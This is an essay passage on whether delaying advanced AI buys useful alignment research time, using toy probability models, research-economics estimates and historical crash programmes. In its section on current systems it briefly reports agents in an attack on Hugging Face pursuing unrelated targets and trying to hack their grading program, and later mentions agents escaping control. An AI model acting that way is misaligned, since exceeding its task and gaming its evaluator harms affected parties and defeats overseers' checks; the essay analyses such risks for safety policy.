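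The resources in his formula could be money or labour as well as time. Applying the formula to calendar time also assumes that solving the problem depends on how many years pass. If it depends on researcher-years instead, a funder could get the same benefit by hiring, since 20 percent more researchers over five years would add the same four points as a sixth year.

### How much the numbers depend on the assumptions

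The illustration above is too confident by Cotton-Barratt's own test. He suggested that people are very uncertain about a problem when they can't name any tenfold range that has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the answer. A log-uniform belief between 1 and 100 years puts 50 percent on each tenfold range. To meet his standard, the belief would have to span about one month to 180 years. Doubling the time then adds 9 percentage points instead of 15, and going from five years to six adds 2.4 points instead of 4.0.

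The formula also depends on when the work began, and alignment research has no obvious starting date. If we count from today and advanced AI arrives in five years, researchers will have had five years in total, and a further year raises the chance of success by 4.0 percentage points. Suppose instead that they have already done twenty years of relevant work without success, and that the total required is at most a hundred. They will then have had 25 years by the same arrival date, and a further year raises the chance by about 2.4 points. Someone who thinks the earlier work was irrelevant to modern systems will choose the later start and get the larger number.

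Repeated failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. After five years without success, someone who started with the 1-to-100-year belief should rule out every requirement of five years or less and spread the remaining probability over the longer ones. The chance of success in the next year is then about 6 percent. It falls to about 4 percent after ten years and reaches its lowest point, 2.7 percent, after about 37 years. It then rises only because the assumed maximum of a hundred years is getting closer, which is a good reason not to trust the model near that limit.

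Cotton-Barratt compared this with another way of representing ignorance, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the chance that one more unit of resources succeeds is α/z, where z is the amount already used and α depends on how hard such problems tend to be. This chance keeps falling as z grows. In both models past effort appears in the denominator, so a problem that remains unsolved after twice as much work is about half as likely to be solved by the next unit. The models differ in how large the chance is to begin with, and neither provides a way to determine that.

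When people have tried only some of the possible approaches to a problem, it is less clear how much they should learn from failure. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who brainstorms approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is. When an approach fails, the idea may have been bad or the problem may be hard. Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches were ever promising, so after the same disappointing decade, one can conclude that the problem needs fifty years and another that people should try different approaches.

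The arrival date is also uncertain, and an extra year helps more if advanced AI comes early. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be five or 25 years away, and the required time is again log-uniform between 1 and 100 years. An extra year then raises the chance of finishing in time by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the five-year case. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) similarly argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, partly because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will probably work on the later risks.

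Soares's toy model supports the opposite advice. It has a floor of 25 years, so an extra year is worthless if advanced AI is only five years away. The two models therefore differ most when advanced AI is close.

### When the slope disappears

The slope depends on wide uncertainty about the minimum time required. If the range is narrow, there is again a threshold for practical purposes. For example, someone might be sure that the minimum is between 20 and 30 years, and consider it log-uniform within that range. If advanced AI were five years away, even ten extra years would not help. If it were 25 years away, one extra year would raise the probability of having enough time by almost ten percentage points.

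People can reasonably be that confident about work they have done many times. Cotton-Barratt mentions proofreading, where experience with single pages lets people estimate the time for a whole book quite well. Nobody has aligned an advanced AI, and Soares doesn't claim to know that the answer lies in a narrow band.

But a firm lower limit would also make a short delay useless, even without a narrow band. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines something of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part that requires 1,000 units. Nobody can finish the task with less than 1,000, however lucky they are with the rest. If alignment has to wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up with better concepts, their education is a similarly predictable part. It might take ten years, in which case having six years instead of five would achieve nothing.

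How much this matters depends on how sure someone is of the lower limit. Someone who thinks there is a 75 percent chance that alignment takes at least ten years, and otherwise holds the log-uniform belief from the illustration, should still value the sixth year at about one point. They would have to be about 97.5 percent sure of the limit to value that year at only a tenth of a point. Soares's reading of the history of physics and mathematics could persuade someone that a lower limit is likely, but being that sure would require much stronger evidence.

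The upper end can also contain a spike of probability. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a slow method is almost certain to work but a quicker one might be found, so the spike falls at the point where the slow method would succeed. One commenter under Soares's post thought that alignment may need people much cleverer than any alive today, and that greatly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years. Anyone who believed that such people would soon solve the problem would put a large share of their probability just after the 30-year mark. They would value each earlier year a little, because it might bring a quicker solution, and the years around the spike a great deal.

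Someone who thinks the problem is probably either trivial or impossible will also expect extra time to help little. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that ordinary development will solve alignment whatever the date, a 40 percent chance that no realistic amount of time will be enough, and a 20 percent chance that the required time is log-uniform between 1 and 100 years. The sixth year then adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment in time, and each doubling of the available time adds about 3.

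In the 2019 interview, Christiano put a lot of weight on the problem being easy. He thought there was a reasonably good chance that everything would be totally fine even if nobody worked on AI out of concern for the long term, and he put the chance of losing most of the future's value at about 10 percent. On his numbers, a delay of any length could reduce the risk by at most ten percentage points. If that reduction were spread evenly over each doubling from 1 to 100 years, every doubling would reduce the risk by about 1.5 points, which isn't far from the half point to a point that the commenter suggested.

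Someone who is almost certain of catastrophe can also expect little from an extra year, because they think the alignment problem can't be solved in the time people are likely to have. In that case, the best use of a delay may be to decide not to build advanced AI, which is a different benefit from finishing the research.

The unknown-minimum argument is awkward for people in between, because a year without a solution barely weakens it. Suppose they support a year's delay because the problem has a 6 percent chance of being solved that year. If it isn't solved, the chance for the following year is still about 5.5 percent. Partial measures at least let people check for progress each year, such as a fall in the rate at which systems fail under testing. With a hidden threshold, they would see much the same results whether they were one year away or forty.

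## The view that late time is worth more than early time

The calculations so far have treated a year of research as equally useful whenever it comes, apart from diminishing returns. Many people who want a slowdown think that a month of research on systems close to advanced AI can lower the risk more than a year of research done long before such systems exist. On this view, safety productivity (how much a given period of safety research lowers the risk) rises as AI becomes more capable.

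If that is right, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. If developers had stopped improving AI for a year in 2014, researchers would have gained a year with that year's systems, but later generations would have stayed at the frontier no longer than they did. A one-year halt now would postpone advanced AI by the same amount, and researchers would spend it with systems that can already break into other companies' computers.

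### Working on the wrong problem

Ord's main reason in 2014 for preferring late work was what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines a researcher who considers AI the largest risk to humanity's survival and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find out that AI was not the most important risk, or that she worked on the wrong part of it. Other AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or she might have achieved more by working on policy. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she exposed herself to bad luck when she could have waited.

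Christiano, for example, changed his mind about what alignment research had to achieve. Someone who spent 2013 to 2019 trying to specify exactly what people want over the very long term would have been working on a problem that Christiano came to think developers could mostly avoid.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools. But he was comparing dates decades apart. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers the date was 2050, so he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. A tenfold increase spread evenly over such a period is only 7 to 10 percent a year. Anyone who thinks next year's research will be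 worth several times this year's has to believe that most of the increase comes near the end.

### What is better done early

Nearsightedness affects some kinds of work much less than others. Ord uses "course setting" to mean finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction. This is worth more the sooner it happens, because everyone wastes less effort on the wrong thing. Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer if it comes early. His example is a university degree, which is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.

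Early investment can also increase the labour available later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do far better while there are still interested people to find, and Ord thought that one early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But fast growth may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

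His last reason for starting early was serial depth, and he was less sure of it than of the others. He was confident that nobody should save all the research for the final year, but he couldn't say whether the benefit of an early start would outweigh the disadvantage of working on the wrong problem.

He therefore recommended that people put more of their effort into recruiting, training and choosing priorities over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. He allowed some early research where it would help with those tasks, for instance by showing whether a risk was credible or by winning academic respect for the subject. One reader argued for more early research, on the grounds that doing interesting research is better than talking about it at attracting people who want to do research. The reader also said that hands-on work teaches things that planning cannot.

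Ord asked when people should work, given when the danger will arrive. When to delay AI is a slightly different question, because the field can keep growing during an early pause and be larger at every later stage. Suppose the stage just before advanced AI lasts two years, and the number of alignment researchers grows by 20 percent a year until that stage begins. An early one-year pause gives the last stage 20 percent more researchers, while a one-year pause during the last stage gives it 50 percent more time. If only researcher-years in the last stage count, the early pause is better only if the field grows by more than 50 percent a year.

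If researchers can start work today that must be done in sequence, a year's pause gives them an extra year to finish it, whether the pause comes now or just before advanced AI arrives. Serial depth is a reason to start such research early, but it doesn't by itself make an early pause better than a late one.

### What researchers can do with current systems

Amodei thinks slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. He writes that studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

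He expects developers to "greatly reduce" the chance of something going seriously wrong if they gain the extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and if they spend it on alignment. He also wants the time for public deliberation about how society should use AI.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that companies use the time for greater "operational excellence", better alignment with human values, interpretability, and more testing and evaluation. Several of these look fairly easy to divide among many people. For example, a company can hire more testers or assign more staff to check its security. Asking for calendar time for them may therefore seem odd.

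Nobody can test a model before it exists. If each generation of models stays at the frontier for six months, researchers have six months to learn from it while it is there, however many researchers there are. They can keep studying it afterwards, but by then a more capable model is in use. In this case calendar time limits the research, even though the research is not a long series of steps that depend on each other.

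That window also seems to be getting shorter. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. If a stage of development that used to take a year now takes six months, a six-month delay doubles the time available to study it. Previously, the same delay would have increased that time by half.

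More capable systems may also do some of the research themselves. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending people against careless or malicious uses of AI. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. For those two weeks, the model can speed up safety research without speeding up the development of its successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work is exempt, and the boundary is blurry. A better way of training models to follow instructions, for example, could count as either safety or capabilities work. The arrangement also helps only if AI is good at alignment research, which people dispute.

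Amodei gives no measurement of how much more productive safety research has become. The best support for his view is that researchers can now observe failures that were only hypothetical in 2014. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

But the comparison with bacteria may also apply to today's models. If advanced AI differs from them as much as they differ from the models of 2023, researchers may be about to repeat the same mistake. Soares expects something like this because he thinks methods that work on current systems will fail on much more capable ones.

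Even a large rise in productivity may leave too much work. If the remaining problems would have taken a century at the old rate, they would still take ten years at ten times that rate. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, holds that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Its members don't believe that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping. This view is compatible with thinking that a year now is worth far more than a year in 2014.

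### Many researchers and few years

Soares answered a more optimistic version of this view with an imaginary dialogue, which he said was based on a true story. In it, he talks to an unusually conscientious researcher who works on making AI more capable. The researcher says that alignment is hard partly because nobody has an artificial mind to study. The researcher hopes to make alignment research possible by building one sooner, and is willing to stop at the brink.

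Soares replies that humanity probably won't have much time at the brink of advanced AI. He argues that several groups tend to discover the same thing at once. He expects the field to publish most of the critical insights before it learns to keep them secret, and thieves to steal others, because the world's computer security is terrible. He also expects excited people to persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

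The researcher grants that few calendar years may be left by then, but expects many more researcher-years, because the best minds will want to work on alignment once a misaligned system is in front of them, the danger seems real, and there is a lot of money in solving it. Soares says this will not be enough even if it all happens, because the plan assumes that little of the work alignment needs must be done in sequence.

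To illustrate their disagreement, suppose 300 people work on alignment for 20 years, for a total of 6,000 researcher-years. In the researcher's plan, 30,000 people work on it for only the last two years, for a total of 60,000 researcher-years. If the essential work consists of eight steps that must be done one after another and take a year each, the small group finishes twelve years early, while the large group completes only two steps.

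The large group could still succeed if studying real systems made each step four times as fast, because eight three-month steps take two years. It could also succeed if the first observations showed that six of the steps were unnecessary. The researcher therefore needs late conditions to speed up the steps or remove some of them, and a larger workforce doesn't guarantee either.

There is some evidence that more capable systems can be easier to understand. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that researchers can mostly make sense of what the parts of large image classifiers trained on a wide range of photographs have learned, but can't do this for a small, simple network trained on handwritten digits. Someone who insisted on understanding the small network first might have spent years on a problem that disappears in bigger ones. The commenter thought the real question was at which level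 of capability researchers learn the most for the calendar time it takes to get there.

Events since then have partly supported Soares's reasons for expecting little time. The leading developers are close together, as he predicted. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told investors it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect its models from theft, so the company thinks its security needs work. But several developers have shown that they are willing to slow down for a few weeks.

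Soares objects to hurrying to the brink and counting on a rush of talent to make up for the lost years, but his objection doesn't apply to stopping there. If the world could stop at the brink for 25 years, researchers would have both the systems they want to study and the time he thinks they need.

### The danger from systems that already exist

A late pause keeps very capable systems around for longer, and those systems may themselves be dangerous. This kind of danger is a state hazard, a risk that accrues for every month a system of a given capability exists. A step hazard comes with each advance in capability, regardless of the advance's speed. People who live beside an active volcano face a state hazard, because the longer they stay, the more likely they are to be there when it erupts. Someone who has to cross a minefield once faces a step hazard. Waiting doesn't make the crossing more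 dangerous, and it may give them time to find a map.

A pause is most attractive if nearly all the danger from AI comes from the next step. But criminals can misuse existing models, thieves can steal them, and agents can escape their developers' control. These dangers continue during a pause, and they are worse during a late pause because the systems can do more damage. An extra year with the systems of 2014 would have carried almost none of this danger.

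Suppose the next step has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of research removes 2 percent of whatever risk is left. After a year's pause, the risk from that step is just under 16 percent. If existing systems add a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the total risk with the pause is about 17 percent, so waiting is clearly better. If they add 0.5 percent a month, the total is nearly 21 percent, slightly higher than without the pause.

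People who favour a pause can reply that the state hazard continues if development goes ahead, because today's systems are replaced by more capable ones, which will usually be more dangerous to have around. Amodei says nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. A pause would prevent this increase in danger by keeping capabilities where they are. Developers can also use the pause to improve security and monitoring, which lowers the state hazard.

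The objection is stronger if a well-aligned advanced AI could quickly protect people from all the weaker systems. Once researchers had finished their work, every further month of waiting would leave people exposed to those systems without any benefit. That is a reason not to prolong a pause after the research stops making progress, but it doesn't justify skipping the research.

### Rivals who catch up

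A developer that stops alone can lose its lead. Amodei estimates, in WPXI's report, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader is eight months ahead and pauses for twelve, a rival that keeps going at the same speed overtakes it after eight. Advanced AI then arrives eight months later than it would have, and the rival builds it.

Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model is a small example. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Lead time that a company uses early is not available at a more dangerous stage. Amodei has the same worry about countries. The Indian Express reports that he thinks slowing down too early could let China close the gap, and that a wider American lead over the next three to five years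 could make it easier to negotiate limits later.

But rivals' progress depends partly on the leader's. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the rest of the field, and he wants to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models. If copying the leader accounts for half of a rival's speed, a rival with nothing new to copy would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap. A leader that paused for twelve months would still be two months ahead. Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from Amodei's admission, arguing that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

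The objection is also much weaker if everyone slows down together. That is why Amodei wants coordination among companies in democratic countries first and then with China. But he also wants to restrict China's access to chips, and these aims may conflict. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the other player sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the player who is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting that player's chip supply does not end it. If the model is right, sharing evidence about the danger with Beijing may do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls.

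### Computing power that piles up

Chip factories keep running while developers wait, so a pause may only postpone progress that then happens all at once. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year and advanced AI needs 32 times as much as developers use today, which puts it five years away. After one year developers stop training larger models, and they start again two years later. By then they have four times as much computing power as their last model used, and they still reach 32 times today's level by the end of the fifth year, so the pause hasn't delayed advanced AI.

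It has also removed the generation of models with four times today's computing power, which researchers would have studied. This loss should especially concern anyone who values late time because researchers can learn from each new generation. A sudden jump gives researchers fewer warnings and less time to repair methods that begin to fail.

The example assumes that computing power is all that matters. If developers have to learn from each generation before they can build the next, they can't jump straight to where they would have been without the pause, so some of the delay remains. A long pause might also discourage investors from paying for so many chips. The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If available computing power doubles every year, it grows by only about 8 percent in six weeks.

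Ideas can also accumulate during a delay. Lifland reports an estimate that if Anthropic delays training for six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two or three days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Presumably the company can use the time for other useful research and start the training run from a better position. The group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would slow this other research too, but the chips would still be available when the cap ended, so governments would need to raise it gradually to avoid a jump.

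### When to use a limited amount of delay

If competition and politics allow only a certain amount of delay, people have to decide when to use it. Formal models, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's multiphase model and Gan's comparison of early and late pauses, include many more factors, but the main trade-off fits in a small table. The table assumes that twelve months of delay are possible, either now or near the end, and shows the benefit in months of research at today's productivity. The last column allows for the possibility that the later delay never happens.

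| Productivity near the end, compared with now | Benefit of 12 months now | Benefit of 12 months near the end | Waiting is better if the later delay is at least this likely to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Twice as high | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| Five times as high | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Ten times as high | 12 | 120 | 10% |

A delay planned for later might never happen. A rival might catch up, governments might lose interest, or progress might become so fast that nobody recognizes the right moment until it has passed. Spreading Ord's factor evenly implies that productivity rises by at most 10 percent over the next year. At 10 percent, postponing the delay by a year makes sense only if the chance of losing it is below about 9 percent. People who expect a sharp rise in productivity can accept a much larger chance.

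Whether extra time is worth more late than early can depend on how much serial work is left and when it can start. Suppose AI will spend 24 more months at about its present level and then six months at a late stage, and a pause could add twelve months to either period. If a chain of steps takes 40 months and researchers can start today, they will finish whichever period is extended. If it takes 60, they will need a longer delay. But if the chain takes twelve months and researchers can't begin until they have late-stage systems, they need at least six extra months at that stage, which a pause now would not provide.

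A rule can spread the delay over time, so nobody has to choose when to pause. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Much of the delay would therefore come after AI research was fully automated, when researchers would have very capable systems to study. For the 14-day version of the rule, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of wide distributions.

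Delaying early can also make more delay possible later. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious and partly to gain time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing.

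## How far more researchers can shorten research

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that hiring more researchers can replace calendar time for the alignment work they consider essential. The alignment field is too small and young to settle the question, but governments and companies have often tried to speed up other kinds of research, and economists have tried to measure how well that works.

### Two models of a larger team

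Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, comes from the study of computers with many processors. Suppose only one worker at a time can do a fraction s of a job, while N workers can share the rest equally. The job then goes faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a project would take one researcher ten years and s is 0.2, four researchers can finish it in four years, spending two on the serial part and two on the rest. Sixteen can finish it in two and a half years. A million would still need slightly more than two years, because adding researchers doesn't shorten the serial part.

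The ten-task project with a four-step chain has an s of 0.4, so its floor is four years. By Amdahl's formula, three researchers would need six years, but they can finish in four. The formula assumes that everyone else waits while one person does the serial part, whereas in this project the others can work on the independent tasks during that time. Good planning can therefore let a smaller team reach the floor, but it doesn't lower the floor.

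Economists usually use a different model, in which L researchers make progress at a rate proportional to L^λ, where λ (lambda) is usually between zero and one. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, which economists call the duplication effect, or "stepping on toes". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two reasons for the waste: researchers may repeat each other's work, and they may struggle to divide up the most valuable research.

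If λ is 0.5, halving the length of a ten-year project takes four times as many researchers, because the square root of four is two. Four times as many people working for half as long use twice as many researcher-years. The table shows the same calculation for other values, relative to the original ten-year project.

| λ | Researchers needed to finish in 5 years | Researcher-years used | Researchers needed to finish in 1 year | Researcher-years used |
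|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 times | the same |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 22 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 16 times | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

Under this formula, a large enough team can finish the project in any amount of time, however short, as long as λ is above zero. With a λ of 0.2, this is possible only in theory, since a team of 100 would have to grow to ten million to do in one year what would otherwise take it ten.

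The two models can look alike for small teams and still disagree badly about large ones.

| Researchers | Duration if 20 percent of the work is serial | Duration if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 5 years |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 5 weeks |

It would be hard to tell which model was right by looking only at teams of up to sixteen people. Most evidence about research comes from fairly modest changes in headcount, so it is a weak guide to what ten thousand new alignment researchers could do. The economists' formula is probably wrong at that extreme. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that existing tools always limit how much research people can usefully do at once.

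Amdahl's floor is not entirely fixed either. The serial share depends on how the job is done, and a new method can let people work in parallel on steps that previously had to be done in order.

### Estimates of the duplication effect

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, an assumption taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Many direct estimates are lower. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on research input, mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, with one set reaching 0.85. A meta-analysis found an average of about 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. The estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research effort by labour, the relevant measure for hiring.

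Halving a project's length takes two and a half times as many researchers at the top of that range and thirty-two times as many at the bottom. Besides differing this widely, the estimates are individually shaky.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the formula to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, using Bloom's figures for the number of researchers. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed. But the standard error was over 0.8, so they could not rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on progress. They concluded that anyone who believes a growing research workforce drove American productivity has to believe it for reasons other than these data.

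λ is hard to estimate because the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together. If ten times as many researchers produce only the old rate of growth, they may be getting in each other's way, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find. λ captures the first effect, while a separate exponent, β (beta), describes how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. To tell the two apart, economists would need periods when the number of researchers jumped while technology stayed about the same. In the American data, researcher numbers and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations help separate the two effects only about as much as three uncorrelated ones would.

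Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates a ratio of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. That ratio fits equally well with a λ of 1 and a β of 1.2, where doubling the effort at a given moment doubles the speed of progress, or a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, where doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41 percent. The ratio helps predict growth over decades, but someone deciding between hiring more researchers and delaying advanced AI needs to know λ itself.

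It is also hard to know whose work to count. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's team wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall and nobody could add up the research behind them. Alignment has the same problem. Researchers who study how networks work, or who make them easier to train, may contribute a good deal to alignment without calling their work that.

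Even an exact λ for the whole economy would be a poor guide to a sudden expansion of one small field, because national research workforces grow by only a few percent a year, which leaves time to train people. The thousandth person to join a field may also be less suited to it than the tenth, but a simple headcount gives them equal weight.

### What companies pay for speed

Studies of single projects address the question more directly. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied 29 product innovations to see how costs rise when a company shortens a project and how far companies run its stages in parallel. They also used managers' estimates to compare the projects' actual durations with the most profitable ones.

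One of their main quantities was the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage by which cost rises for each percent cut from the schedule. If wages are the only cost, the duplication formula implies an elasticity of (1 − λ)/λ. That is one third at a λ of 0.75, one at 0.5 and four at 0.2. Researchers could in principle estimate λ from project records, without decades of national statistics. But a company carries out each project once, at one speed, so somebody has to guess what it would have cost at another speed. The companies in the sample also had products they could define and budget for, which makes them poor evidence about research whose goal is still vague.

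The economist F. M. Scherer studied the same trade-off in weapons programmes. His *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) describes three ways to finish sooner. A manager can put more people on a task, with diminishing returns. The manager can start a step before the previous one has produced all its information, at the risk of having to redo it. Or the manager can have several teams try different approaches at once, in the hope that at least one works.

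The last of these can save a lot of time at a moderate price. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer 1966) gives an example with ten possible approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Trying them all together takes one period and costs ten units. Trying them one after another, and stopping at the first success, takes four and a half periods on average and costs four and a half units. Getting the answer about four and a half times as fast therefore costs a little over twice as much. Scherer concluded more generally that the more valuable the result, the more approaches people should run at once. When a catastrophe is at stake, the fact that some effort will be wasted is therefore a weak objection to running many approaches at once.

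He also explained that when researchers try approaches in order, each failure can help them improve the next attempt, whereas ten teams who start on the same day can't learn from each other's results. Scherer thought ideas probably spread more effectively from earlier projects to later ones than between projects running side by side. He added that teams inside one organization tend to stay close to the ideas its leaders favour, so their approaches may all be variations on the same idea. His example was the US Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks for protecting missiles as they re-enter the atmosphere.

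An example that Scherer takes from the economist Richard Nelson shows that parallel work can shorten a project only up to a limit. An air force wants a new fighter and can pay for several prototypes at once, each of which takes 20 months. A design has a 40 percent chance of being good, which means another 20 months of development, and a 60 percent chance of being mediocre, which means another 50. With one prototype the average wait is 58 months. With two it falls to just under 51, and the programme becomes slightly cheaper, because a mediocre design costs so much to finish. With more prototypes the average approaches 40 months but can't go below it, because even a good design needs 20 months for the prototype and 20 for development.

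Parallel search also depends on being able to recognize success. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. He could do that because he could see whether a lamp lit and how long it lasted.

### Adding people late

Fred Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted to oversimplifying. Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people who would otherwise be finishing it. A larger team also has more pairs of people who must keep each other informed, and doubling a team of ten roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

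An example shows when his rule holds. Ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager hires ten more. The newcomers train for two months, during which they produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team then needs another half month, so it finishes two weeks later than it would have without the new hires. If the original ten had a year of work left, the same hiring would cut that to seven and a half months. In this example, hiring saves time only if more than three months of work remain, which is one and a half times as long as the training takes.

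Training an alignment researcher takes much longer than two months. If it takes two years and places the same demands on colleagues, doubling the field finishes the work sooner only if more than three years of work remain. Anyone who expects advanced AI in two years and hopes a late influx of researchers will solve alignment would need recruits who require little training or can learn without help. Experienced scientists from nearby fields might qualify.

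Brooks based his rule on experience, mostly of one very large project, not on a measured sample. The rule is about programmers who must fit their work into one system. It applies less to people who can work on separate problems, as Soares says most leading alignment researchers can.

### The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a government solving a scientific problem with money and people. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and physicists explained the result within weeks. The US Army took charge of the bomb programme in the summer of 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945.

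The project used all of Scherer's methods. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. According to Scherer, American officials began by supporting five ways of producing material for the bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million, and carried four into production. They could not have identified the best one in advance, because the ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge looked like one of the two best options, but less than a year later the project cancelled its centrifuge plant. Engineers also overlapped the stages by starting to build the full-scale reactors in Washington State before the pilot reactor in Tennessee had run.

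Some steps still had to wait for others. The Los Alamos laboratory planned to use plutonium in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of the material into another. When the first reactor-made plutonium arrived in 1944, measurements showed that the bomb would go off too early and fizzle. Nobody could have made those measurements without a reactor to produce the samples. The project recovered because a small group had been working in parallel since 1943 on implosion, a different way of setting off the bomb, and the laboratory could move most of its effort to that.

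Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines, was faster still. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Moderna, one of the companies the programme funded, started its first human trial in March and a trial of 30,000 people in July. The programme backed several types of vaccine and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so the government would have had to throw away the doses of any that failed.

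More money could not shorten every wait in Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The two doses were given four weeks apart, and regulators asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. Recruiting more volunteers could not shorten either of those waits. Researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo, and recruiting could shorten that wait because a trial twice as large collects infections about twice as fast.

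Both stories look less remarkable if we count the earlier research. Researchers had already worked on messenger RNA, the type of molecule in Moderna's vaccine, for about thirty years. Research on related coronaviruses had shown them which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The bomb project began after the discovery of fission, when physicists already knew that a chain reaction might release enormous energy. So these programmes are good evidence about how fast people can turn a central idea into a working product, but not about how fast people can find such an idea when given more money.

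These crash programmes are also famous because they worked, so a list of them leaves out little-known failures. Scherer knew of no systematic evidence on how widely people use parallel approaches. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often a well-funded rush succeeds.

### The war on cancer

A newspaper advertisement in 1969 urged President Nixon to conquer cancer by 1976. In 1971 he signed the National Cancer Act, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute roughly tripled over the next five years. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

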